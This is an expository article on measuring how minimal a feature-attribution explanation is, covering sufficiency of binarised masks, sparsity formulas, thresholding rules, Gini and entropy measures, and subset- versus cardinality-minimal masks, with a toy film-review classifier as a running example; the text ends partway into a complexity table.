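# Sparsity of binarised attribution masks as a measure of how minimal an explanation is

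## What is an attribution mask, and when does it suffice to explain a prediction?

A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" for a photograph or "positive" for a film review. Many classifiers for text and images are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's internal numbers why it chose a particular label. One response to this problem is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the label. Marking each part "keep" or "drop" according to its score produces a binary mask, and the mask's sparsity is the share of the input it drops. Researchers widely use sparsity to measure how minimal an explanation is, but it means little unless the kept parts still produce the label. There are several ways to check that.

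### From scores to a mask

The parts of an input are its *features*. A feature is usually a word in a text, a column in a table, or a pixel or patch of neighbouring pixels in an image. With $n$ features the input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and an *attribution map* is a list of $n$ scores, one per feature. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) describes the scores as real numbers that indicate how important each feature was and in which direction it moved the prediction.

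A toy classifier labels a review positive if it contains "superb", or if it contains both "funny" and "moving", and negative otherwise. It labels the ten-word review "A funny and moving film with a superb lead performance" positive because the review meets both conditions, though either would be enough. Dropping a word means deleting it.

One standard way to score the words is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. If we add the ten words to an empty review one at a time, a word's Shapley value for a yes/no classifier like this one is the share of all possible orders in which that word flips the label from negative to positive. "Superb" flips the label unless "funny" and "moving" both come before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so "superb" scores 2/3. "Funny" and "moving" score 1/6 each, and the other seven words score zero.

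Thresholding this map at 0.5 keeps only "superb", so the mask is a list of ten digits with a one in eighth place and zeros elsewhere. Thresholding at 0.1 keeps all three words. A mask is often easier to write as the set $S$ of features it keeps, such as {superb}.

No threshold yields {funny, moving}, because "superb" scores higher than both words. A map divides credit among individual features, whereas a mask is a claim about a group. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) draw the same contrast in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*: Shapley values distribute a group's worth among its members, whereas they look for a small group that is certain to reach a given worth. Some methods therefore search for the mask directly. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) repeatedly remove the feature whose removal lowers the model's score least,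 until none remain. They then put features back in reverse order until the score is high enough again.

### The masked input

Testing a mask means running the classifier on a *masked input*, written $(x_S; z)$. Features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and every other feature takes its value from $z$, the *fill-in*. If the features are numbers and $m_i$ is the mask's digit for feature $i$, the masked value is $m_i x_i + (1 - m_i) z_i$. For the review, the fill-in is empty because the words outside $S$ are deleted.

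A neural classifier $f$ scores each label and predicts the one with the highest score, $c(x) = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$. A mask is *sufficient* when the classifier predicts the same label for the masked input as for the original, $c(x_S; z) = c(x)$.

| Kept words | Text the classifier receives | Label | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | "superb" | positive | yes |
| funny, moving | "funny moving" | positive | yes |
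| funny | "funny" | negative | no |
| all ten | the whole review | positive | yes |

{superb} and {funny, moving} share no words, and each is enough alone. This also happens in real models. Carter and colleagues found three non-overlapping subsets of a single beer review, each enough for a network's positive prediction about the beer's aroma. They also showed that if a model takes the maximum of scores computed on separate groups of features, and each group is just enough to reach the decision, their procedure returns each group as its own subset. If the model takes the minimum, the procedure returns one subset containing all the groups. The example classifier takes the maximum, with "superb" as one group and "funny" and "moving" as the other.

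A definition of "the same prediction" must also state how much the model's output may change. Keeping the top label is a loose standard, because with two labels the model's probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 while the top label stays the same. Carter and colleagues instead require the score on the masked input to stay above a chosen threshold. Wang and colleagues use the model's expected score for a similar reason, pointing out that a doctor cares about the odds of cancer, not just a yes or no.

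The default decision is an awkward case. A review with none of the three words is negative and stays negative even when every word is deleted, so the empty mask suffices for it. When the fill-in alone produces the decision, Carter and colleagues return no subset, reasoning that it is hard to say what in that input was responsible.

### Three forms of sufficiency

So far we have used a single fixed $z$. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing definitions into baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficiency, based on how they treat $z$.

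*Baseline sufficiency* fixes one $z$ in advance and requires

$$c(x_S; z) = c(x).$$

The baseline might be an all-black image, the average value of each feature in the data, or, for language models trained with one, a special token that stands for a missing word. Checking takes one extra run of the model, but the result applies only to that $z$.

*Probabilistic sufficiency* draws the fill-in from a distribution $D$ and requires the label to survive most of the time:

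$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big[\,c(z) = c(x) \;\big|\; z_S = x_S\,\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \delta.$$

Here $z$ is a whole random input, the condition $z_S = x_S$ fixes the kept features at their original values, and $\delta$ is the failure rate we accept. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each dropped word of the review stays deleted or is restored. With only "funny" fixed, the label is positive if "superb" or "moving" is restored, which has probability 3/4. So {funny} is sufficient at $\delta = 0.25$ but not at $\delta = 0.05$. The sets {superb} and {funny, moving} are sufficient at any $\delta$.

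*Robust sufficiency* allows no exceptions within some region $R$:

$$c(x_S; z) = c(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in R.$$

For continuous inputs, $R$ is often a small ball around the original, $\{z : \|x - z\|_p \le \epsilon\}$, so dropped features may change only slightly. In the strictest version, they may take any value. The masks {superb} and {funny, moving} are sufficient even then, because no word can turn this classifier's label negative. If the classifier also labelled every review containing "not" as negative, both masks would remain sufficient under deletion but would no longer be robustly sufficient, since a fill-in could contain "not".

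A robustly sufficient mask is also sufficient for any single baseline inside $R$, and for any distribution confined to $R$ with $\delta = 0$, but the reverse does not follow. Robust sufficiency is also the hardest form to establish, because it requires a proof that covers every fill-in in the region. In their image experiments, Bassan and colleagues looked for a label-flipping fill-in with an adversarial attack, a guided search for the most damaging small change. Failing to find one is good evidence of robust sufficiency, but not a proof. Probabilistic sufficiency is intermediate in difficulty. Wäldchen and colleagues show that computing the probability exactly is intractable in general, but sampling usually gives a decent estimate.

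The same mask can be sufficient under one form of the check and insufficient under another. Bassan and colleagues took masks that kept about 9% of the pixels of handwritten digits, a sparsity of roughly 0.91, and checked the same masks in all three ways. The sufficiency rate, meaning the share of test images whose masks were sufficient, was 97.5% under the robust check, 91.1% with random pixel values and 16.1% with black pixels. The robust check probably gave the highest rate, even though it covers every allowed change to the dropped pixels, because it allowed only small changes. No dropped pixel could move by more than 0.12, whereas the random and black fill-ins can wipe out the digit's strokes.

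Notation varies between papers. Wäldchen and colleagues, and Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, use $\delta$ for the required probability itself, so a higher $\delta$ makes the requirement stricter, whereas in the formula above it makes the requirement more lenient.

### Where the idea came from

The text version goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, who wanted a model to justify its ratings by pointing at phrases, which they called rationales. They trained two networks together. A generator tags each word of a beer review with a one or a zero, and an encoder predicts the rating from the words tagged one. If $y$ is the true rating, the cost of a selection $m$ is

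$$\|\mathrm{enc}(m, x) - y\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|,$$

which penalises wrong ratings, the number of kept words, and switches between keeping and dropping. The last term pushes the generator towards whole phrases. For the beer's appearance, the better of their two generators kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of its selections fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as describing appearance. This is not quite sufficiency as defined above. The cost compares the encoder's output with the true rating and not with a prediction from the full review, and the encoder learns from selections alone.

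Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, started from an image classifier that somebody had already trained. They searched for a mask by gradient descent, filling in with a constant colour, noise or blur. In their "deletion game" the aim is the smallest region whose removal makes the score for the label collapse. In their "preservation game" it is the smallest region that keeps the score up:

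$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x; m)),$$

where $\Phi(x; m)$ is the masked image and $f_c$ the score for the label. Only the preservation game looks for a sufficient mask, and the masks they display mostly come from the deletion game. Nor were these masks binary. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that Fong and Vedaldi let each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and penalised the sum of the values in place of a count of kept pixels. Someone still has to cut such a mask at a threshold to get ones and zeros.

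*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the probabilistic form. An anchor is a rule that keeps the prediction the same with probability at least 0.95 when the rest of the input varies, so $\delta = 0.05$ in the notation above. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is {not, bad}. To test it, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones, so that the input still resembled a sentence.

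The robust form originated separately, in logic. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, looked for the smallest set of features that, once fixed, makes all the others irrelevant to the decision. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant, and *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) computes explanations of the same kind with automated reasoning tools. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, named them "sufficient reasons". In their example, a college admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has at least one of a previous application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. The exam and the earlier application together are one sufficient reason for his admission, and the exam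 and the work experience are another. Darwiche and Hirth define a sufficient reason as minimal. Bassan and colleagues use the same phrase for any set of features that fixes the prediction, even if some of the features are unnecessary, and "sufficient mask" has that broader sense here.

Wang and colleagues put the logical and probabilistic approaches in one framework. For a logical reason, the prediction must hold with probability 1, while Anchors estimates a lower probability by sampling. Research on text and images has also been converging, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) optimises masks on trained models to obtain the kind of rationale Lei and colleagues had in mind.

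### Why sufficiency needs a size beside it

Sufficiency alone is easy to satisfy. A mask that keeps every feature leaves the input unchanged, so the label cannot change, whatever the model or fill-in. Many partial masks are sufficient too. The ten-word review has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible masks, and 640 of them are sufficient under deletion: the 512 that keep "superb", and the 128 that drop "superb" but keep both "funny" and "moving". Nearly all of them also keep words like "with" and "lead" that don't affect the label.

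Sparsity alone is also trivial to maximise, because the empty mask has the highest possible sparsity for every input. Between the empty and full masks, sparsity and sufficiency conflict. Wäldchen and colleagues note that requiring a higher probability of preserving the prediction generally requires a larger set of features.

Methods differ in how they combine sufficiency with small size. Lei and colleagues penalise each kept word. Bassan and colleagues train a network to output a score between 0 and 1 for each feature along with its predicted label. They keep the features that score at least 0.5 and add the sum of the scores to the training loss. Wang and colleagues look for the most sufficient set of at most $k$ features, while Wäldchen and colleagues fix the required probability and look for the smallest set that meets it. All of these methods assume that smaller masks are better, and Lei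 and colleagues explicitly assume that a short selection is interpretable.

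## How is the sparsity of a binarised mask calculated?

The calculation takes one line. If a mask keeps a set $S$ of the input's $n$ features, and $|S|$ is the number of features in that set, then

$$\text{density} = \frac{|S|}{n}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}.$$

For the ten-word review, {superb} has a sparsity of 0.9 and {funny, moving} 0.8. Most of the difficulty is in turning scores into ones and zeros and deciding what counts as one feature, both of which happen before this calculation.

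The formula uses only the mask and the length of the input. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways of evaluating explanations proposed in 362 publications into 41 groups. Mask size falls in the first group, "explanans size" ("explanans" is their word for the output of an explanation method), which they count as a measure of parsimony. They cite 51 publications for this group, and only two groups have more. They also class it among the metrics that need no access to the model. It therefore takes little compute, but a mask gets the same score whether or not the kept features still produce the label. Their review uses "minimality" for a separate metric, which applies to counterfactual explanations and measures how little of the input must change to get a different prediction.

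### Averages, and papers that mean the opposite

To describe a method, researchers average over many inputs. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explanation methods for networks whose inputs are graphs, gives the version common in that field:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of graphs, $|m_i|$ is how many nodes, edges or node features the explanation keeps in graph $i$, and $|M_i|$ is how many the graph contains. Each graph has equal weight, regardless of size. Pooling the counts across graphs gives a different answer. If a method keeps 1 word of a ten-word review and 50 words of a hundred-word review, the average of the two sparsities is 0.7, but the pooled sparsity is $1 - 51/110 \approx 0.54$.

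More seriously, some papers use "sparsity" for the share *retained*. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, define it this way and test sufficiency at "sparsity levels" of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50, which are sparsities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 in the terms used here. A reader who missed the definition would mistake their smallest masks for their largest.

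Graph papers aren't consistent either. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph-network explanations, describes earlier work as measuring sparsity by the fraction of features selected, which is density. Its own "sparsity" is an entropy, explained below, and a lower value means a more concentrated explanation. The methods it describes as having "high sparsity" therefore spread their scores almost evenly.

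### Four ways to get a mask

A fixed threshold needs normalised scores to work across attribution methods, because different methods produce scores on different scales. Dembinsky and colleagues describe min-max scaling as widely used. It maps the smallest score to 0 and the largest to 1. The review's Shapley values are 2/3 for "superb", 1/6 each for "funny" and "moving", and zero for the rest. Since the smallest is already zero, min-max scaling divides each value by the largest, giving 1, 0.25 and 0.25 for the three words. A threshold of 0.5 then keeps one word (sparsity 0.9), and a threshold of 0.2 keeps three (sparsity 0.7). No threshold gives 0.8, because "funny" and "moving" are tied, and there is still no way to select {funny, moving} without "superb", which scores higher.

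When some scores are negative, the mask can depend on whether absolute values are taken before scaling. Suppose three features score 0.6, 0 and −0.6, where the negative sign means that the feature counted against the label. Min-max scaling turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0, so a threshold of 0.4 keeps the first two features, although the second had no effect. Taking absolute values first would keep the first and third. Both masks keep two features, but not the same two, and both procedures could be described as "thresholding the normalised scores".

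Some researchers calculate the threshold from the map itself, for example by using its mean score. Rathee and colleagues found that the mean was so low that the masks kept almost every node available to the model. In another test, they turned film reviews into graphs and applied the mean threshold to scores from GNNExplainer, a popular explanation method for graph networks. The average mask had 149, 158 or 168 nodes for three of the networks and 410 for the fourth. The fourth network's reasoning and the shape of the score distribution could both contribute to this difference, and sparsity can't separate their effects.

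The **top-k** rule keeps the $k$ highest-scoring of $n$ features, so the sparsity is $1 - k/n$ by construction. Because the researcher chooses $k$, this sparsity doesn't measure how concentrated the model's evidence was. Top-k is useful for comparing methods at equal mask size. Researchers usually try several sizes. For example, Rathee and colleagues use 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the features and average the results.

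The nominal percentages can be misleading on short inputs. Hase and colleagues round the number of words up, so for a ten-word review their 5% and 10% levels both allow one word, and their four levels give sparsities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Top-k also needs a rule for ties, since "funny" and "moving" tie for second place in the review. Because top-k always selects k words, top-5 must include two words that scored zero.

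A fixed $k$ can also limit a method's score on other tests. Rathee and colleagues added ten decoy edges per node to a citation network, retrained the model, and checked whether explanations included the decoys. With $k = 20$, a perfect explanation could reach a precision of only 0.5, because at least half of the selected items had to be something else. Zorro, which outputs binary masks directly and determines their size itself, returned 33 to 45 nodes on average in the same test, so its precision is hard to compare with that of the other methods.

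**The shortest sufficient prefix.** Here we rank the features by score and keep adding them, highest first, until the masked input gets the original label. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features, the rule picks

$$k^* = \min\{\,k : c(x_{S_k}; z) = c(x)\,\}.$$

For the review, $k^* = 1$ because "superb" is enough alone, so the sparsity is 0.9. Carter and colleagues use a procedure of this kind to put features back, and they take the ranking from their own removal step. Unlike with top-k, the sparsity is now measured, and it can differ between inputs. But it depends on the ranking, the fill-in and the tolerance as well as the model. A poor ranking that puts "film" and "lead" first would give $k^* = 3$ or more for the same classifier.

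Bassan and colleagues' network learns a nearly binary mask, with a penalty on the sum of the scores and a cut at 0.5. The sum equals the number of kept features only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. If ten features each score 0.4, the sum is 4 but the cut keeps none of them. At 0.6 each, the sum is 6 and all ten are kept. Sparsity therefore has to be calculated from the mask after the cut. Sufficiency also has to be checked with that mask, because the model may never have been given an input masked that way.

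Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable assessment once a method optimises for it, which is another reason to be careful with learned masks. They have counterfactuals and surrogate models in mind, but I think the warning also applies to a network trained with a size penalty, because the high sparsity of its masks partly reflects the weight given to that penalty.

The choice of rule also determines whether sparsity can change when the scores change but their ranking doesn't. Squaring the review's normalised scores gives 1, 0.0625 and 0.0625. This preserves the ranking but raises the sparsity at a threshold of 0.2 from 0.7 to 0.9.

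| Rule | Words kept, original scores | Sparsity | Words kept, squared scores | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | superb | 0.9 | superb | 0.9 |
| Threshold 0.2 | superb, funny, moving | 0.7 | superb | 0.9 |
| Top 3 | superb, funny, moving | 0.7 | superb, funny, moving | 0.7 |
| Shortest sufficient prefix | superb | 0.9 | superb | 0.9 |

The same holds for any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Top-k and the sufficient prefix use only the order, whereas a fixed threshold also uses the gaps between scores. This matters because attribution methods are mostly claimed to rank features sensibly, and few people would say that squaring a heatmap makes the explanation more minimal.

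### What counts as a feature

The number of features a mask keeps at a given sparsity depends on how finely we divide the input. Image researchers often group pixels into a fixed grid of patches, or into "superpixels", which are irregular regions of similar colour. The table shows how many features a mask keeps at two levels of sparsity, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Input | Features | Kept at sparsity 0.90 | Kept at sparsity 0.99 |
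|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word review | 10 words | 1 | impossible unless empty |
| 500-word review | 500 words | 50 | 5 |
| 28 × 28 handwritten digit | 784 pixels | 78 | 8 |
| 224 × 224 photograph, 16 × 16 patches | 196 patches | 20 | 2 |
| 224 × 224 photograph, single pixels | 50,176 pixels | 5,018 | 502 |

A sparsity of 0.9 therefore means keeping one word in one case and several thousand pixels in another. The masks from Bassan and colleagues that kept about 9% of a digit's pixels kept roughly 71 of them. The number of features also limits sparsity, since a non-empty mask has a sparsity of at most $1 - 1/n$. For the review this maximum is 0.9, which {superb} reaches, while a pixel mask with the same sparsity is far below its maximum.

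Changing the unit can reverse a comparison between two methods. Suppose the first method keeps 20 scattered pixels of the photograph, each in a different patch. Its sparsity is 0.9996 in pixels, but 0.898 in patches if we keep every patch that contains one of those pixels. The second method keeps three whole patches, or 768 pixels, so its sparsity is 0.985 in either unit. It is much less sparse than the first method in pixels, but much sparser in patches.

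Language models often split a word into several tokens, which can also change a mask's sparsity. If "superb" became two tokens while the other nine words stayed whole, a mask that kept only that word would keep 2 of 11 features, and its sparsity would fall to 0.82.

It is also easy to inflate the denominator. Many text models pad short inputs with blank tokens up to a fixed length. If we padded the review to 512 tokens and counted the blanks as dropped features, {superb} would have a sparsity of 0.998, although the explanation is the same. A graph neural network with $k$ layers can only use nodes within $k$ steps of the node it is classifying, and Rathee and colleagues compute explanations within that neighbourhood. Keeping 20 nodes from a neighbourhood of 40 gives a sparsity of 0.5. Dividing by all 2,000 nodes in a larger graph would give 0.99, although the other 1,960 nodes could not have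 affected the prediction.

Sparsity also depends on whether nodes or edges are counted. In a graph with 8 nodes and 12 edges, a path of three edges has an edge sparsity of 0.75, but it includes four nodes, so its node sparsity is 0.5. GNNExplainer scores edges, and Rathee and colleagues convert these to node scores by giving half of each edge's score to the node at each end, so the conversion affects the size of the final mask.

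### Measures that need no threshold

Because sparsity depends so much on the threshold, some researchers skip binarisation and measure how concentrated the attribution scores are. The two most common measures are the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, and Shannon entropy.

Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, use the Gini index. They sort the $d$ scores from smallest to largest, write $\phi_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest, and compute

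$$G(\phi) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d - k + 0.5}{d},$$

where $\|\phi\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute scores. (With signed scores, it makes sense to take absolute values before sorting.) Equal scores give 0. A single non-zero score gives $1 - 1/d$, which approaches 1 only when there are many features.

Entropy, the measure in *BAGEL*, first divides the scores by their sum to get shares $p_i$ and then computes

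$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

A single non-zero score gives 0 and $n$ equal scores give $\log n$, so here lower means sparser.

The Gini index and the entropy can both take a binary mask as input. For a mask that keeps $k$ of $n$ features, the Gini index equals $1 - k/n$, the ordinary sparsity. The entropy is $\log k$, so it depends only on the number of kept features. With natural logarithms, $e^H$ is therefore the number of equally scored features that would have entropy $H$. For the review, $G = 0.8$, halfway between the sparsities at our two thresholds, and $e^H$ is about 2.4 words.

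On real-valued scores, the two measures can rank maps differently by sparsity. An example is the pair of four-feature maps A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and B = (0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07).

| Measure | A | B | Sparser map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.50 | 0.54 | B |
| Entropy, natural logarithm (lower is sparser) | 0.69 | 0.74 | A |
| Sparsity, keeping every non-zero score | 0.50 | 0 | A |
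| Sparsity, keeping scores at least half the largest | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |

A has exactly two features, whereas B has one dominant feature and a faint background. Entropy penalises the background more heavily than Gini does. Neither measure is wrong, but even without a threshold, choosing a formula means choosing how much small scores should count.

In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) object to entropy on similar grounds. They explain classifiers of time series, such as heartbeats or the power use of appliances, and ask whether an explanation is simpler over time or over frequency. In one example, the time version had twice as many features as the frequency version and many tiny scores. These added up to give it the higher entropy, 3.50 against 3.35, although its plot looked much cleaner. Entropy also gives the same value to two high scores among a hundred features and two among a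 thousand, but Rezaei and Liu think the second should count as sparser.

Their replacement scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, writes $E_i$ for the scaled score of feature $i$, and computes

$$\mathrm{Spr} = \left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - E_i)}{n-1}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

Without the exponent, this measure is very close to ordinary sparsity averaged over every threshold. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, a feature with a scaled score of 0.25 stays in the mask for a quarter of the range, so the average density is the mean of the scaled scores. For the review, that mean is 0.15, so the average sparsity is 0.85, and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ gives 0.94. However, min-max scaling introduces a weakness. It turns B's three background scores into zeros, so B gets a perfect score of 1.

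Rezaei and Liu added the exponent because, without it, the scores in most cases fell between 0.90 and 1 for all the attribution methods they compared, which made the methods hard to tell apart. That range implies that the average scaled score was about 0.1 or less, probably because a few very high values set the scale and left the rest near zero. Raising the scores to a power spreads them out. With $\beta = 10$, 0.90 becomes 0.35 and 0.99 becomes 0.90. The order of any two maps stays the same, but the gap between them depends on $\beta$, and the order of two dataset averages can change.

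When all the masks are small, their binary sparsity values are also squeezed together near 1. A mask with a sparsity of 0.90 keeps ten times as many features as one with a sparsity of 0.99, though the values differ by only 0.09. It's usually clearer in this case to report density or the number of features kept.

A concentration measure can also fail to reflect what people see in a map. Suwal and colleagues compared heatmaps for traffic-sign classifiers before and after pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights. By eye, they judged the pruned networks' maps to be sparser and clearer, with the outline of a pedestrian standing out. But on the American sign dataset, pruning a trained network changed the Gini index by at most 0.01, and pruning before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.25. Their visual judgement rests on a few displayed examples and no user study, so it may be mistaken.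 Another possible explanation is that the Gini index ignores position. Shuffling a heatmap's pixels would destroy the outline but leave the Gini index, entropy and ordinary sparsity unchanged. Dembinsky and colleagues list spatial compactness as a separate metric for this reason.

None of these formulas can detect an explanation that is small because it is wrong. Rezaei and Liu had this problem with LIME, a method that scores features by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. LIME usually picked only a few features, so its maps were very sparse. On recordings of spoken digits, replacing the moments it picked with zeros changed the predicted label for 0% of the samples. Rezaei and Liu therefore reported a sparsity score only where this replacement changed at least half of the labels.

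## When is a small mask a minimal one?

Even a small mask that preserves the label can contain features it doesn't need. In the review example, {superb, funny} and {funny, moving} are both sufficient, and each keeps two of the ten words, for a sparsity of 0.8. But the first mask doesn't need "funny", since "superb" is sufficient alone, whereas the second stops being sufficient if we drop either word.

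A sufficient mask can be minimal in two senses. It is *subset-minimal* if removing any feature or group of features makes it insufficient, and *cardinality-minimal* if no sufficient mask keeps fewer features.

| Kept words | Sparsity | Sufficient? | Subset-minimal? | Cardinality-minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| funny, moving | 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| superb, funny | 0.8 | yes | no | no |
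| film, lead | 0.8 | no | no | no |

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that every cardinality-minimal mask is also subset-minimal, but the reverse doesn't hold. The terms are easy to misread. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) call the weaker property, subset-minimality, "minimal" and the stronger one, cardinality-minimality, "minimum", as logicians usually do.

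### Dropping one feature at a time

The usual way to find a subset-minimal mask is greedy deletion. We start with a mask that keeps every feature and go through the features in some order. We permanently drop each feature if the current mask would still be sufficient without it, and otherwise keep it.

If we go through the review from left to right, we can drop every word before "superb" because "superb" is still there. We have to keep "superb", but we can then drop "lead" and "performance", which leaves {superb}. If we go from right to left, we can drop "performance", "lead" and "superb" because "funny" and "moving" are still there, and we end with {funny, moving}. Each run takes ten checks, whereas trying every mask takes 1,024. Both results are subset-minimal, and the order alone determines which one we get.

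Greedy deletion tests only single removals, but a sufficient mask is subset-minimal only if removing any group of features would make it insufficient. Testing single removals is enough if sufficiency is *monotone*, meaning that adding features to a sufficient mask never makes it insufficient. If we could remove a group of features and still have a sufficient mask, we could then put back all but one of them and the mask would remain sufficient, so removing that one feature alone would have worked too. Monotonicity also makes one pass enough, because a feature that we can't remove now can't be removed later, when fewer features remain.

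Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that robust sufficiency is monotone. If the label stays the same under every allowed change to the dropped features, it also stays the same when some of them keep their original values, because leaving a feature unchanged is one of the allowed changes.

Baseline sufficiency is not always monotone. For example, a classifier might label a text positive if it contains "superb" together with either both or neither of "not" and "bad". It labels the review "superb, not bad" positive, but deleting any one of the three words makes the label negative. Greedy deletion therefore keeps all three words and gives a sparsity of zero. Yet {superb} is sufficient, because deleting "not" and "bad" together keeps the label positive. The three-word mask is only *one-step minimal*, meaning that removing any single word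 makes it insufficient.

The same mask is minimal under robust sufficiency, where each dropped word may be either present or absent. {superb} then fails because "bad" could appear without "not".

Probabilistic sufficiency isn't monotone either. Suppose each dropped word of "superb, not bad" returns with probability 1/4. If we fix only "superb", the label is positive when the other two words both return or both stay out, which has probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625. If we also fix "bad", the label is positive only when "not" returns, so the probability falls to 0.25. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that this makes minimal masks harder to find even for decision trees, which are among the simplest classifiers. Finding a subset-minimal mask for a tree takes polynomial time when the label must hold for every fill-in, but is NP-hard when the label need only hold with a given probability.

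This affects methods in current use, such as *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026), which explains classifiers of 3D point clouds by dividing each object into regions and replacing the dropped regions with random realistic patches. A set of regions counts as sufficient if the predicted label stays the same with at least a chosen probability. Xing and Lagniez acknowledge that without monotonicity, a check of single removals certifies "only one-step minimality". Their search also skips every subset of a set that has failed, which is safe only under the same assumption. So their guarantee that a completed search finds a set of minimum size also depends on monotonicity, and it can fail for probabilistic sufficiency.

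### Better orders and bigger steps

Because the order matters so much, it makes sense to use the model to choose it. Carter and colleagues do this in Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), which removes the least damaging feature at each step and then puts features back in reverse order. The set it returns is one that was still present at some point in the removal phase. The next removal from that set was the least damaging one available and still pushed the score below the threshold, so any other single removal would have done so too. The returned set is therefore always one-step minimal, and it is subset-minimal if sufficiency is monotone.

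SIS also keeps removing words after the label has flipped, so it can find a smaller mask where greedy deletion has to stop. On "superb, not bad", every first removal makes the text negative. If SIS removes "not" first, it removes "bad" next, which makes the text positive again, and it returns {superb}. If it removes "superb" first, it returns all three words. SIS doesn't guarantee the smallest mask either. On the ten-word review, most removals tie, and if we break ties from right to left, SIS returns {funny, moving}.

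The better order takes more computation. With $n$ features, SIS tries $n$ removals, then $n-1$, and so on, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$ runs of the model. That is 55 runs for the review, 307,720 for a 784-pixel digit, and about 1.26 billion for a 50,176-pixel photograph. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) observe in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that methods like SIS and Anchors often merge features into fewer units first, or concentrate on predictions with a wide margin, to keep the search practical.

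*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to drop many features at once. It uses delta debugging, which programmers developed to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. The features are internal units of an image classifier. In a convolutional network, they are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which is a grid of activations. In a vision transformer, they are the vectors that represent image patches. Dropping a unit means setting it to zero.

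The procedure splits the current set into two halves and tries dropping each. If the label survives, it discards that half and starts again on what is left. If neither half can go, it splits the set into four parts, then eight, and so on down to single units. Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight units, of which only units 2 and 4 matter:

1. Dropping units 1–4 changes the label, but dropping 5–8 doesn't, so 5–8 go.
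2. Neither half of {1, 2, 3, 4} can go, so the procedure tries single units and drops unit 1.
3. Neither part of {2, 3, 4} can go, so it tries single units again and drops unit 3.
4. Neither unit of {2, 4} can go, and the procedure stops.

This takes eleven checks, whereas greedy deletion would take eight. The method can need fewer checks than greedy deletion on larger sets, where one check can discard hundreds of units. In the worst case, though, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of units.

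Khadka and colleagues say they aim to find the smallest subset, but that their procedure guarantees only a "1-minimal" one, their term for one-step minimal. Even that guarantee can fail in networks where each unit adds independently to the final scores, because there they test every unit just once. Suppose three units contribute +2, +2 and −3 to the predicted label's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of +1. Without the first unit the lead would be −1, so we keep it, and we keep the second for the same reason. We then drop the third, and the lead rises to +4. The pass ends with two units, although either alone would give a lead of +2. A second pass would fix this, as would the restarts in the full procedure.

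The number of units kept doesn't determine pixel sparsity, because a single feature map can cover most of the image. The test also zeroes internal units rather than pixels, so it doesn't show that the highlighted pixels would be sufficient as an input.

### How hard it is to find the smallest mask

None of these procedures guarantees a cardinality-minimal mask, and results in complexity theory make it unlikely that any fast procedure could do so for every neural network. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved results for networks with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. The difficulty of finding a minimal mask depends on the form of sufficiency.

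| Sufficiency | Complexity of finding a smallest mask | What a reported mask size establishes |
|---|---|---|
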